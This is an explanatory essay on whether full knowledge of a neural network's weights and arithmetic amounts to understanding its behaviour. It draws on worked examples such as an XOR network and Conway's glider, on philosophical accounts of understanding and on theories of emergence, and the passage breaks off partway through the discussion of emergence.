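# Can the emergent behaviour of a statistical model be "not understood" when its parts are known?

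## What is known about a trained statistical model

A statistical model is a formula with adjustable numbers that are fitted to data. One example is a straight line fitted to a set of measurements. Another is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which has billions of adjustable numbers fitted to text. Anyone with a copy of such a model can print every number in it and redo every calculation that leads from an input to an output. People disagree about whether being able to do this means understanding the model.

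Some people see little mystery. A computer scientist who explained the technology to a Zen community, in the talk *What is an LLM?* (2026), told his listeners that language models are "just doing arithmetic, on a very large scale". Tathe, in *Your AI Is Not Thinking. It's Multiplying Numbers*, is blunter: "At the bottom, it's matrix multiplication. That's it." (Matrix multiplication is a way of multiplying and adding numbers laid out in tables. Tathe goes on to warn that this does not make the result uninteresting.)

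*Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a 2023 research summary by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, takes the opposite view. Its researchers wrote that they understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, since each neuron performs simple arithmetic, but that "we don't understand why those mathematical operations result in the behaviors we see". In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) quotes this remark to support what he calls "creation without understanding". He admits that the phrase exaggerates a little, because engineers did set out to build these networks.

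Component knowledge is knowledge of a system's parts, their arrangement and the rules they follow. The sufficiency claim is that once someone has component knowledge of a system, nothing about it can meaningfully be called "not understood". To deny it is to say that a person can have all of that knowledge and still not understand something definite about what the system does. In the modest working sense used here, to understand a behaviour is to be able to say how it would differ if some input or part changed, by reasoning from an account one has grasped rather than merely running the system.

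### From a fitted line to a network

The line y = a + bx can be fitted to two observations, y = 2 at x = 1 and y = 4 at x = 2. Fitting it means choosing a and b so that its predictions come close to the observations. The loss measures how far off the predictions are, and is often the average of the squared errors. With a = 0 and b = 0, the line predicts 0 both times, so the errors are 2 and 4 and the loss is (4 + 16)/2 = 10.

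Gradient descent is a rule for reducing the loss. For each adjustable number, calculus gives the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases, which here is −6 for a and −10 for b. The rule multiplies each rate by a small step size and subtracts the result from the number. With a step size of 0.1, a becomes 0.6, b becomes 1, and the loss drops from 10 to 1.06. Further steps bring the line towards y = 2x, which fits both observations exactly. A person can then interpret the result, since b is how much y rises when x rises by one.

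A neural network chains together many small formulas of this sort. According to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), the basic unit, or neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a function whose graph is not a straight line. The simplest such function, and perhaps the most common, is max(0, z), which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into 0. Units that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Researchers commonly use "weights" for all the adjustable numbers, including biases. The bend in the function matters because, as Havlík points out, a stack of layers that only multiplied and added would be equivalent to a single layer.

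### A network small enough to work by hand

The task has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). The correct output is 1 when exactly one input is on, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this "exclusive or".

A linear formula fitted to these four cases can do no better than output 1/2 every time, according to *Deep feedforward networks*, a set of notes on a standard textbook chapter. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single threshold unit, which outputs 1 when w1·x1 + w2·x2 + c is above 0 and outputs 0 otherwise, also fails.

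- With both inputs off the answer should be 0, so c is at most 0.
- With one input on the answer should be 1, so w1 + c and w2 + c are both above 0. Their sum, w1 + w2 + 2c, is then above 0 too.
- Taking away one c, which is at most 0, cannot make that sum smaller. So w1 + w2 + c is above 0, and the unit outputs 1 when both inputs are on, where the answer should be 0.

Three units in two layers are enough. Jurafsky and Martin give a solution that they take from the textbook by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues:

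h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The middle units h1 and h2 are called "hidden" because they are neither input nor output. The results for the four cases are as follows.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network's output depends on how its hidden units are combined. The last column is 1 exactly when one input is on, and neither hidden unit produces that column by itself. The unit h1 counts how many inputs are on, and h2 is 1 only when both are. The output is the count, minus 2 when both inputs are on. Changing the 2 in the last formula to a 1 makes the outputs 0, 1, 1, 1, so the network now computes "at least one input is on", although h1 and h2 are unchanged.

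Someone who has followed this arithmetic can answer almost any question about the network. If both inputs are 0.5, for example, h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and the output is 1, so "exactly one input is on" describes the network correctly only for the four cases in the table. For a system this small, the sufficiency claim seems right, or nearly right. But the phrase "exactly one input is on" does not appear in the formulas, and the reader had to spend a minute working it out from them. Jurafsky and Martin also note that they stipulated these weights, whereas in real networks a training program finds them.

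### Next-token prediction

A language model applies the same ingredients to text. *The Simple Mathematics of Large Language Models* (Breeden, 2026) begins with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 50,000. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The cat sat on the", "mat" might get a high probability and "democracy" a low one. This vocabulary allows about 10^47 different contexts of just ten tokens, which is too many to store in a table, so the model has to be a function that can also handle contexts that were not in its training data.

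The function first turns each token into a list of numbers, typically between 1,000 and 10,000 of them. A layer then replaces the list at each position with a weighted average of lists from other positions in the text. The model calculates each position's share of the average by multiplying the lists by tables of weights and comparing the results, so the shares depend on the text. "Bank" can therefore end up with a different list after "money" than after "river". Between the averaging steps, units with a bend in them, like h1 and h2, transform each list further. Engineers call this arrangement the transformer. At the end, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

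Training sets the weights, which start out random. The training program runs the model on a passage and checks the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.69 if the probability was a half and 4.6 if it was a hundredth. Gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and the program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody programs in the grammar or decides which layer will handle information about rivers. Breeden says that "the structure is found, not specified." He compares this with the credit risk models he knows, where analysts also let a program solve for the unknown functions, and the resulting functions may or may not match anything identifiable in the world.

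"Next-token prediction" is a slightly loose description of a finished chatbot, because developers follow the first round of training with further rounds that shape how the model answers people. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* complained that the phrase oversimplifies the models people use. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, replied that it popularises a technical fact with more than one component, including the architectural fact that the model produces its words one at a time.

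The weights are fixed after training, so the network is in theory deterministic, as Havlík says, and gives the same output for the same input. A chatbot's answers vary mostly because the system deliberately picks each token at random from the probable ones, and slightly because of rounding differences in the hardware.

### What is known, and to whom

The component knowledge of a large model comes to a fairly long inventory.

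| Item | What it consists of | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The formula: the number and size of the layers and the order of operations | The developer, and everyone else if the developer publishes it |
| Learning rule | Gradient descent or a variant, with its settings | Textbooks give the method; the developer has the settings |
| Objective | The loss that training lowers | Textbooks give the general form; the developer has the details of later rounds |
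| Training data | The text | The developer, as files |
| Final weights | Every adjustable number, to the last digit | The developer, and anyone at all if the weights are free to download |
| Intermediate values | The output of every unit for any chosen input | Anyone who has the weights and a computer able to run them |

"Having" these things means being able to look them up. Training sets run to trillions of words, and a person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need about 7,600 years to read one trillion.

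Some facts about language models are unknown to the public only because companies keep them secret. OpenAI published the design of GPT-3, including its 96 layers, but companies have not released such details for most newer commercial models, according to the newsletter article *How Your AI Actually Works*. A leak would reveal these details, but their absence doesn't affect the sufficiency claim, which concerns a person who has the whole inventory of parts.

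Anthropic's researchers were in that person's position with the networks they studied. They could record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input. But they could not read what a neuron does the way one reads the slope of a line. Anthropic gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Its arithmetic is no harder than that of h1, but nobody can describe what it does as briefly as one can say that h1 counts the inputs that are on.

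### Where the two sides part

In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, the writer Gyges argues that people understand whatever somebody had to write down to make the network: the matrices and how they stack, gradient descent, and the objective. But they do not understand the end result of training "in any deep way". For example, a model asked for a poem about bees in a particular metre produced one. Gyges knows that the model was responding to a request and that its training data contained poems, mentions of bees, and poems about bees, but does not know how the matrices led to that poem. Nobody could have predicted the poem by reading the training code.

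Gyges grants that a language model is glorified autocomplete and a bundle of statistics about words, and does not argue here that it has a mind. Gyges calls the phrase "just statistics" "correct but misleading" because most people who hear "statistics" think of one or two numbers, whereas a network contains millions or billions of connected ones. Gyges adds that rivers are just water, but one learns almost nothing about any given river from knowing this.

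Researchers in the field similarly distinguish between knowing how to train a model and knowing how the trained model works. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of attempts to find the computations inside trained networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compares developing a model to gardening. You plant the seed, water it and pull up the weeds, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?"

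The critics accept nearly all of these facts but reject the conclusion. Several argued this in the comments on an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. One described neural networks as a tool for tuning parameters until a function fits, and asked, "What the heck is there to understand more than this?" Another wrote, "We write, design and therefore understand neural nets algorithmically", and argued that the black box appears only when people deliberately overlook the quite simple mathematics. A third compared the weights to the coefficients of a fitted curve, and likened asking what each one stands for to asking for the name of each byte in a recording of a Beethoven symphony. In reply, another reader wondered whether this critic saw "the difference between what something's function is and how it works".

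In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Bender takes a view related to the critics'. She raises the idea that people can presumably understand what they can build, and in that light finds it "quite suspect" when promoters of language models call the source of their systems' capabilities mysterious. But she mainly disputes the capabilities themselves. She argues that developers infer them from scores on particular tests, and that this inference has no support without a theory of how the system as built produces its right answers. Her article is therefore weak support for the sufficiency claim, because such a theory is very close to what Anthropic's researchers say they are missing.

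Another commenter at The Algorithmic Bridge took a position in between. "In some sense, we know exactly how it works," this reader wrote, since all the trillions of calculations are open to view, but people lack a way to reduce them to something a brain can grasp. The reader suggested that smarter people might be able to work out from the calculations why a network behaves as it does. The reader supposed that the disagreement was partly "a matter of semantics", but thought that working this out would be "bigger than merely knowing how a neural network works".

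## What it means to understand a system

Some of this disagreement is about the word "understand". In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) complain that people who say nobody understands these systems are not using "understanding" as a technical term, and that the word helps to sell artificial intelligence by making it seem mysterious. Philosophers have tried to define the word, and their accounts help us state more exactly what the two sides disagree about.

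### Facts and connections

A person can know a fact in isolation. For example, someone who looks out of the window can know that it is raining without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop (*Understanding*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). Understanding depends more on connections between facts. To understand why a cup of coffee spilled, a person links the spill to something else, such as a knee that knocked the table.

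Facts are also easier to pass on than understanding. If you tell me that the next train arrives at 4:15, I know it too. But students who hear a teacher explain how type 2 diabetes works may remember every sentence and still not see how the parts fit together. Some philosophers think this difference is exaggerated. Someone who arrives late and says "traffic" seems to pass on an understanding of the delay at once, because the listener already knows how traffic makes people late.

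A network's weights are like train times in that someone can have all of them without knowing how they connect. A developer can hand over billions of weights in a file, but the recipient still lacks the kind of background knowledge that makes "traffic" a sufficient explanation. Anyone who claims that knowing the parts is enough for understanding must therefore also show either that knowing the facts brings knowledge of their connections, or that there are no connections worth knowing beyond those in the formulas.

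### Answering what-if questions

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that an explanation lets people answer questions about what would have happened if someone had intervened to change one thing. A falling barometer predicts a storm, for example, but pushing the needle down by hand would not cause one, so the reading does not explain the storm. The working sense of "understanding" used here comes largely from this idea.

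An example from the philosopher Bradford Skow counts against the view that answering a what-if question is enough for understanding. Suppose someone knows that a strip of litmus paper turned red because it touched acid. This person knows that the paper would not have turned red without the acid, and so can answer a what-if question. But Skow thinks the person does not yet understand why the paper turned red, because that would require knowing how the acid turns it red. Skow was criticising a different principle about explanation, but the example applies equally to this view.

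The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies. The first is that Skow's requirement would rule out most everyday understanding. For example, people seem to understand that their eyes are watering because they are chopping onions, though few of them know the chemistry. The second is that the person with the litmus paper does understand, but not very much. This reply fits Woodward's account well. On this view understanding comes in degrees, and a chemist understands more because they can answer more what-if questions, such as what would happen with a weaker acid or a different dye.

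Neural networks raise a harder problem. Anyone with the weights and a computer can answer a what-if question by changing the input or a weight and running the network again. If this counted as understanding, everyone with a copy of a language model would already understand everything about its behaviour, and the sufficiency claim would be trivially true. But a person could do much the same with a sealed machine by turning its dials and writing down what happened, and they would learn each answer only after trying it. Understanding therefore has to require that the answers come from an account the person has grasped. A philosopher of science arrived at a similar requirement while thinking about scientific theories in general, which is some evidence that it wasn't added just to win this argument.

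### Seeing consequences without exact calculation

The philosopher Henk de Regt (2017), as Beisbart reports in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, defines understanding a phenomenon as having an explanation of it that fits the evidence, does not contradict itself, and rests on an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible to someone to the extent that they can draw inferences from it without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who pictures a gas as particles hitting the walls of a sealed container can see, without calculating the exact pressure, that heating the gas will raise it, because the particles will move faster and hit the walls harder and more often.

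The small "exclusive or" network passes this test. If somebody changes the 2 in its last formula, h1 − 2·h2, to another number, a reader who remembers that h2 is 0 unless both inputs are on can see that only the output for that case will change. Nobody could look at the weights of the neuron Anthropic described, which was active for academic citations and Korean text among other things, and make this kind of prediction. Whether a behaviour with no short explanation could ever pass the test is a separate question.

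Intelligibility depends on the person, but it is not a matter of taste. A student may fail to understand a theory that is obvious to the teacher, so "nobody understands this network" might describe the limits of people rather than anything about the network. Still, a given person either can or cannot draw the right inferences from a theory, and someone else can check. Knowledge also depends on the person, since one has to believe something to know it, yet few philosophers conclude that knowledge is merely subjective.

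Kareem Khalifa's more basic objection is that de Regt and others have mostly repackaged older theories of explanation. He thinks that understanding something is simply knowing a correct explanation of it. This could help the critics of the previous section. In Carl Hempel's older theory, one explains an event by deriving it from a law and the initial conditions. For example, one can derive that a metal bar rusted from the damp air, the bar's composition and a law that connects them with rust. One can derive every output of a network in the same way from its weights, its input and the rules of arithmetic.

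But philosophers have found that deriving an outcome is not enough to explain it, and Beisbart requires an explanation to leave out irrelevant information. In a well-known example, somebody puts a spell on some salt. All salt under a spell dissolves in water, so one can derive that a spoonful of it will dissolve, but the spell has nothing to do with it. The complete calculation behind one word from a language model includes billions of multiplications, and it does not show which of them made a difference. So Khalifa's view leaves open whether the full calculation is an explanation or only contains one.

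### Grasping how the facts hang together

Other philosophers start from the mind of the person who understands. Jonathan Kvanvig says that to understand a subject is to grasp the "explanatory and conceptual connections between various pieces of information" in it. He requires the information to be true and the person to have put it together sensibly given their evidence, but he allows them to have come by it through luck. In his example, someone reads a history of the Comanche that is full of errors, and the reader's dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth. Kvanvig thinks this reader could come to understand Comanche history.

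Many philosophers find it hard to believe that understanding can come from luck. Grimm (2006) argues in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* that understanding is a kind of knowledge, and that luck can undermine both in the same way. Suppose a faulty measurement happens to lead a researcher to the right account of what a neuron in a neural network does. The researcher may understand the neuron on Kvanvig's view, but on Grimm's they would first have to test the account in some reliable way.

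A second complaint is that "grasping" is a metaphor. In later work, Grimm tries to explain it by comparing what people grasp to a map of dependencies, in which each point stands for something that can vary and the arrows show what depends on what. Someone who has taken in the map can imagine changing one value and follow the effects along the arrows, much as a good mechanic can anticipate how altering one part of an engine will affect the rest. Khalifa replies that abilities like this are "especially unspecial", because ordinary scientific testing of an explanation already involves them.

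Alison Hills lists the abilities, which is useful whether or not they are special. Beisbart gives six of them, and they are easy to try out on the "exclusive or" network. The fact to understand is that the output is 0 when both inputs are on, and the explanation is that the network counts two inputs and then takes away 2. Someone who understands this can do the following:

- follow the explanation when another person gives it
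- put it in their own words
- get from the explanation to the fact
- get from the fact to the explanation
- work out what would happen in a slightly different case: if the network took away only 1, the output would be 1
- explain a slightly different result: if the output were 1, the network must have taken away 1

The last two are what-if questions, so this account ends up close to Woodward's.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an account must be strictly true to provide understanding. The ideal gas law, for example, ignores the forces that molecules exert on each other at a distance. Catherine Elgin concludes that understanding can rest on something false. Michael Strevens thinks the law helps because it shows that these forces make no difference to the behaviour in question. On either view, "exactly one input is on" is a good account of the small network only for someone who doesn't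 need to know about inputs between 0 and 1.

### Which property, by what standard, and for whom

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker probably wants to know which button to press. An explanation of short-range radio waves would not help them, but it would be the right answer for an engineering student who asked the same question.

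The claim "we understand the network" is incomplete until we specify which property is understood, by what standard, and by whom. A person may understand how to get useful answers out of a chatbot, or why adding layers to it lowered the loss, and have no idea why it gave a wrong date in one conversation. The standard could be predicting how often that error will occur, or saying which change to the prompt would remove it. The claim could be about the developer's engineers, the public or anyone at all.

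Paul Humphreys built the last of these points into his definition of epistemic opacity, which he developed for computer simulations and which Ratti (2026) quotes in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. A process is essentially opaque to a person at a given time if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. If every multiplication in a large language model matters, the model meets this definition for everyone, because no one can take them all in. If only a few things matter, such as a pattern that a researcher could describe in a page, the model may be opaque today but not next year.

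Opacity is also different from unreliability. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that astronomers can establish that an opaque method is reliable by checking its results against those of other methods. Scientists trusted microscopes in a similar way. So someone can say that nobody understands a model without objecting to its use, and a record of correct answers does not show that anyone understands how the model produces them.

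### Marr's levels and the chess program

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand a system that processes information: what it computes and why, the procedure it uses, and the physical material it runs on. A chess program illustrates these levels well, especially when compared with a neural network trained to play chess.

| Level | Chess program written by a programmer | Chess network |
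|---|---|---|
| What it computes | A good legal move for each position | The same |
| By what procedure | For example, look four moves ahead and add up the value of the pieces | The arithmetic is known; what it amounts to in chess terms has to be found out |
| In what hardware | A computer chip | A computer chip |

Suppose someone playing against a computer program wants to set a trap that closes after six moves. If the program looks only four moves ahead, it will probably fall into the trap. If it instead looks up positions in a stored list, the player should make unusual moves that take the game off the list. To choose a strategy, the player needs to know which method the program uses. Knowing that it tries to win, or how its chip switches currents, doesn't help, because both kinds of program try to win and can run on the same chip.

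Guest and colleagues say that experts do understand neural networks. Experts know the structure because they designed it, and they know what the networks are for and what mathematical function they are supposed to approximate. Most of this knowledge belongs to Marr's top and bottom levels, the computational and the implementational. The programmer of the ordinary chess program also wrote the algorithm, Marr's middle level. The people who trained the network did not choose how far ahead it looks, and looking ahead may not even be a good description of what it does.

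A critic can answer that the middle level is known too, because multiplying and adding these particular numbers is a procedure. This is fair, and Marr's levels do not refute it. But most procedures can be described coarsely or finely, because their steps break down into smaller ones. The weights give a very fine description, and the player with the trap needs a coarser one. Guest and colleagues also rightly point out that all computational systems, even pendulums, behave in ways that people cannot predict, and that experts still grasp them. The player, however, only needs to know roughly how many moves ahead the program calculates, and can do this without predicting every move.

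Robin K. Hill, a lecturer in computer science, raises a different doubt in Communications of the ACM. She asks why people who open up a network that recognises dogs are puzzled not to find a unit for "wet nose". The network has no reason to divide up dogs as people do, and people may not even recognise dogs by the features they name. She concludes that deep learning is a "white box" which looks mysterious only when people try to force it into familiar concepts. This is a good argument against requiring each unit to match a human word, but it has less force against the what-if standard of understanding. A network that told wolves from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background, and someone who knows this can predict how it will classify a photograph of a dog in the snow. A description that used no familiar word like "snow" would also meet this standard if its predictions were equally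 good.

### Understanding the model and understanding other things

Discussions of whether people understand AI often mix up four questions that can have different answers: whether people understand the computation that a trained model carries out, whether they understand the training that produced it, whether they understand the part of the world it deals with, and whether the model itself understands anything.

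Florian Boge, as Doboszewski and Elder summarise him, distinguishes opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it learns. A person might know in detail how gradient descent changed the weights and still not know what the network now detects in an image. Conversely, a researcher might work out exactly what a network does but not know why training led to it. The distinction leaves open whether knowing about the training could make up for not knowing what the network learned.

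Understanding the world through a model is another kind of understanding. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) begins with an old model by the economist Thomas Schelling. He put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin that had fewer than 30% of its own kind among its neighbours. The board ended up segregated. These rules are easy to understand, but they did not explain why actual cities are segregated until researchers found evidence that people's preferences about their neighbours affect where they move. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty", because it concerns the link between the model and what it represents.

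Sullivan then compares neural networks that are about equally opaque. One recognises skin cancer in photographs. Doctors already know a great deal about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer, so the link is strong, and Sullivan thinks the network can help them understand why a mole needs a biopsy. Another network looked at pairs of photographs from dating sites, one of a gay person and one of a straight person. With five pictures of each person, it told them apart 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But the network was partly picking up grooming and the way people pose, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Learning how the network works would not by itself supply the missing evidence about hormones.

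Beisbart is more doubtful about what people can learn from such networks. He argues that people can use a network's output to understand why something happened only if the network contains an explanation of it, and scientists usually do not know whether it does. The understanding in the skin cancer case does seem to come mostly from dermatology. But Sullivan's main distinction holds despite this objection, because Schelling's model shows that people can understand a model well without knowing whether it explains anything in the world.

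John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980, is about whether the model itself understands. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. He receives Chinese writing, follows the rules for manipulating symbols, and hands out replies that make sense to Chinese speakers. Searle says that neither the man nor the room understands Chinese, and that a computer running a program is in the same position. In *repetition vs intelligence*, Egan (2025) applies a familiar reply to language models. He says that no single neuron in a brain understands anything either, and that the man, the rulebook and the room together do understand Chinese.

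Neither answer settles whether people understand the room. Agreeing with Searle or Egan does not explain how a rulebook can produce sensible replies to questions its author never saw. So showing that a language model understands nothing would not show that people understand the model.

### How people overrate their own understanding

Asking people whether they understand something is a poor way to find out. De Regt distinguishes understanding from the feeling of understanding, and argues that one can have either without the other. In experiments published in 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed how easily people mistake the feeling for understanding.

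*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure used to measure what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how things work. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again on the same scale, their ratings were lower. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals. Keil (2003) reports that people were greatly surprised by their own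 ignorance. Later researchers found the effect in experts as well as novices.

The usual interpretation is that people notice the gaps in their explanation as they write it. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* casts some doubt on this. In three preregistered studies, people who tried to explain one thing also lowered their ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. After trying to explain a zipper, for instance, they said they knew less about how snow forms. Perhaps the exercise makes people more modest about their knowledge in general.

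These experiments are a reason to give little weight to anyone's confidence in their own understanding, including that of researchers who believe they have found out what part of a network does. A better test is to ask for the explanation and see which questions it can answer. The experiments do not test the sufficiency claim, because the participants did not have complete knowledge of the parts of a zipper, and they do not show that any particular expert on neural networks is overconfident.

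### When "not understood" says something

The psychologist Daniel Heck says in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (2026) that scientific explanations are always incomplete, since complete understanding would require knowing every variable and condition. If any gap makes something "not understood", then nobody understands zippers or the weather either, so a useful claim that nobody understands neural networks has to be more specific.

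The claim "P is not understood" is clear enough to be true or false if it names a question about P and a standard for answering it, and if one can state what would make it false. "Nobody understands AI" fails this test because it doesn't name a question. "Nobody understands why the small network outputs 0 when both inputs are on" passes if the standard is Hills's list of abilities, but it is false, since anyone who has followed the arithmetic has those abilities.

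Saying that the neuron that was active for both academic citations and Korean text is "not understood" could mean that nobody can write a one-page description of it that lets a reader correctly predict, for nine out of ten new passages, whether it will be active. This claim includes both a question and a standard for answering it. Someone could disprove it by writing the page and testing it on new passages. Knowing all the neuron's weights would not disprove it unless the person who knew them could also write the page.

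The same test applies to critics who say "We know exactly how deep learning works." They are right if they mean which operations the computer performs. But if they also mean whether a chess network will fall for a trap six moves deep, they should be able to give the answer before the game and explain how they got it.

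## What makes a property emergent

People who disagree about whether anyone understands a network's emergent behaviour often also disagree about what "emergent" means. Some use the word for anything a whole can do that its parts cannot do alone. Others use it for behaviour that nobody expected, or for abilities that large models have and small ones lack.

### Sums and arrangements

The mass of a heap of sand is the sum of the masses of its grains. But whether the heap will slide when one more grain lands on it depends on how the grains lie. The philosopher William Wimsatt, in *Aggregativity* (1997), gave four conditions that a property of a whole must meet to be merely a sum of what its parts contribute:

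- It stays the same when parts swap places or when similar parts replace them.
- Adding or removing parts changes only its amount.
- It stays the same when someone divides the whole up and puts it back together.
- The parts neither boost nor weaken each other's contributions.

The mass of the heap meets all four conditions. Its stability fails the first, because moving grains from the base to the peak can start a slide. Wimsatt counts a property as emergent, roughly, if it depends on how the parts are organised, and he thinks very few properties meet all four conditions. Emergence in this sense is therefore common, and it is compatible with explaining a whole by its parts. For example, a clock keeps time only because its gears mesh in a certain way, and a clockmaker can explain its timekeeping by describing how they mesh.

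The small "exclusive or" network also has an emergent property in this sense. Its last step computes h1 − 2·h2. Swapping the two hidden units in that formula changes the outputs for the four cases from 0, 1, 1 and 0 to 0, −2, −2 and −3, although the units themselves stay the same.

### Strong and weak emergence

David Chalmers, in *Strong and Weak Emergence* (2006), calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if it arises from a lower level but nobody could deduce the truths about it from the truths about that level, even in principle. He thinks consciousness is the one clear example. He calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if the truths about it are merely unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level.

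Mark Bedau had already defined weak emergence differently in *Weak Emergence* (1997). On his definition, a weakly emergent property follows from the parts and their rules, but one can derive it only by simulating the system step by step. It need not be surprising. According to Havlík, Bedau held that even an imaginary calculator with unlimited powers would have to simulate such a system to determine what state it reaches.

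A network's outputs are not strongly emergent, since a computer produces them all by doing arithmetic with the weights. The legal scholar Kim (2024) reaches the same conclusion in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* Kim takes strong emergence to require new causes that act on the parts from above, and finds none in a neural network. A single neuron cannot do what the trained network does, just as a single brick cannot provide shelter, but the numbers and the rules of calculation determine everything that happens. Kim therefore calls the network's ability to make predictions weakly emergent.

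This is convincing so far, but Kim also says that one can "exhaustively" explain the ability in terms of the parts, and the only argument for this is that the parts exhaustively determine it. The example of the salt under a spell showed that these claims differ, because a derivation can be correct without revealing what made a difference. Kim grants that people have limited insight into how the numbers and operations translate into meaning. Researchers mean much the same thing when they say they do not understand a network.

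### A moving pattern made of cells that stay put

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which became famous in 1970, shows how a property can follow from simple rules that do not mention it. The game has no players. It takes place on an endless grid of squares called cells, each of which is either live or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones, and all the cells change at once according to three rules:

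- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

In the pattern below, O marks a live cell and a dot marks a dead one.

```
Start    Step 1   Step 2   Step 3   Step 4

.O..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..O.     O.O.     ..O.     .O..     ..O.
OOO.     .OO.     O.O.     ..OO     ...O
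....     .O..     .OO.     .OO.     .OOO
```

In the first step, the top cell and the cell at the left end of the row of three die, because each has only one live neighbour. The dead cells just above that left-hand cell and just below the middle of the row become live, because each has three live neighbours. The reader can check the other steps the same way. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell further down and one cell further right.

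This pattern is called a glider. The rules are the same everywhere on the grid, so the glider keeps moving in the same way unless something blocks it, and after 400 steps it will be 100 cells down and 100 cells across. The cells themselves stay in place and only turn on and off. The glider's motion depends on how its five live cells are arranged, and if they were scattered far apart, they would all die at the next step.

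Someone who knows about gliders in Conway's Game of Life can ignore the individual cells and track only a position and a direction. This description is much shorter than a list of cells, and one can use it to work out what would happen under different conditions, such as where the glider would end up if it started ten cells further left. If the glider hits something, the description stops working and one has to go back to the cells.

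The glider is an awkward example of weak emergence in Bedau's sense, because after simulating four steps a person can predict the rest without simulating them. A better example is the R-pentomino, another arrangement of five live cells. It spreads irregularly and takes 1,103 steps to settle into still shapes, blinking ones and a few departing gliders. People learned this by running the simulation, and nobody knows a shortcut.

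### Taking apart and building up

The physicist Philip Anderson made the best-known argument about emergence in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but argued that being able to reduce everything to simple laws does not mean being able to rebuild the world from them. As systems get larger and more complicated, new properties appear at each level, and scientists need new concepts and research to understand them.

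One of his examples starts with ammonia, a molecule shaped like a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The pyramid turns inside out about 30 billion times a second, so over time it favours neither direction. A sugar molecule is much larger and practically never turns into its mirror image. Living things make sugar in only one of the two forms. The physical laws governing the molecule are the same for both forms, so to predict which one to expect, a scientist also has to know something about the molecule's history.

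Anderson's argument does not refute the sufficiency claim, because it concerns someone who tries to rebuild the world knowing only its laws. Someone with component knowledge of a network also knows how all its parts are arranged, including every weight, and can reproduce its behaviour by running it. Anderson also argues that even when scientists know what a system consists of, they may need different concepts to understand what it does. This point is more relevant to networks. One such concept is the "glider", which does not appear in the rules of the Game of Life.

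### Shorter descriptions that still predict

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) build on Anderson's argument. They think scientists should call a property emergent only if a coarse-grained description, which uses fewer variables, can predict the behaviour without the details. For example, describing water molecule by molecule requires the position and momentum of each one, whereas fluid dynamics predicts the flow from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure. Engineers can likewise build a bridge without quantum mechanics. A property can be emergent in this sense without any sudden change.

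Krakauer and colleagues also contrast two sources of order. In "knowledge-out" emergence, found in physics and chemistry, large numbers of simple parts that follow simple rules can produce a complex structure. Quartz, for instance, generates a voltage when squeezed because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms bond, and nobody designed or selected it to do so. In "knowledge-in" emergence, systems such as brains, economies and language models take in much of their structure from a complicated environment, and learning or evolution adjusts their parts individually.

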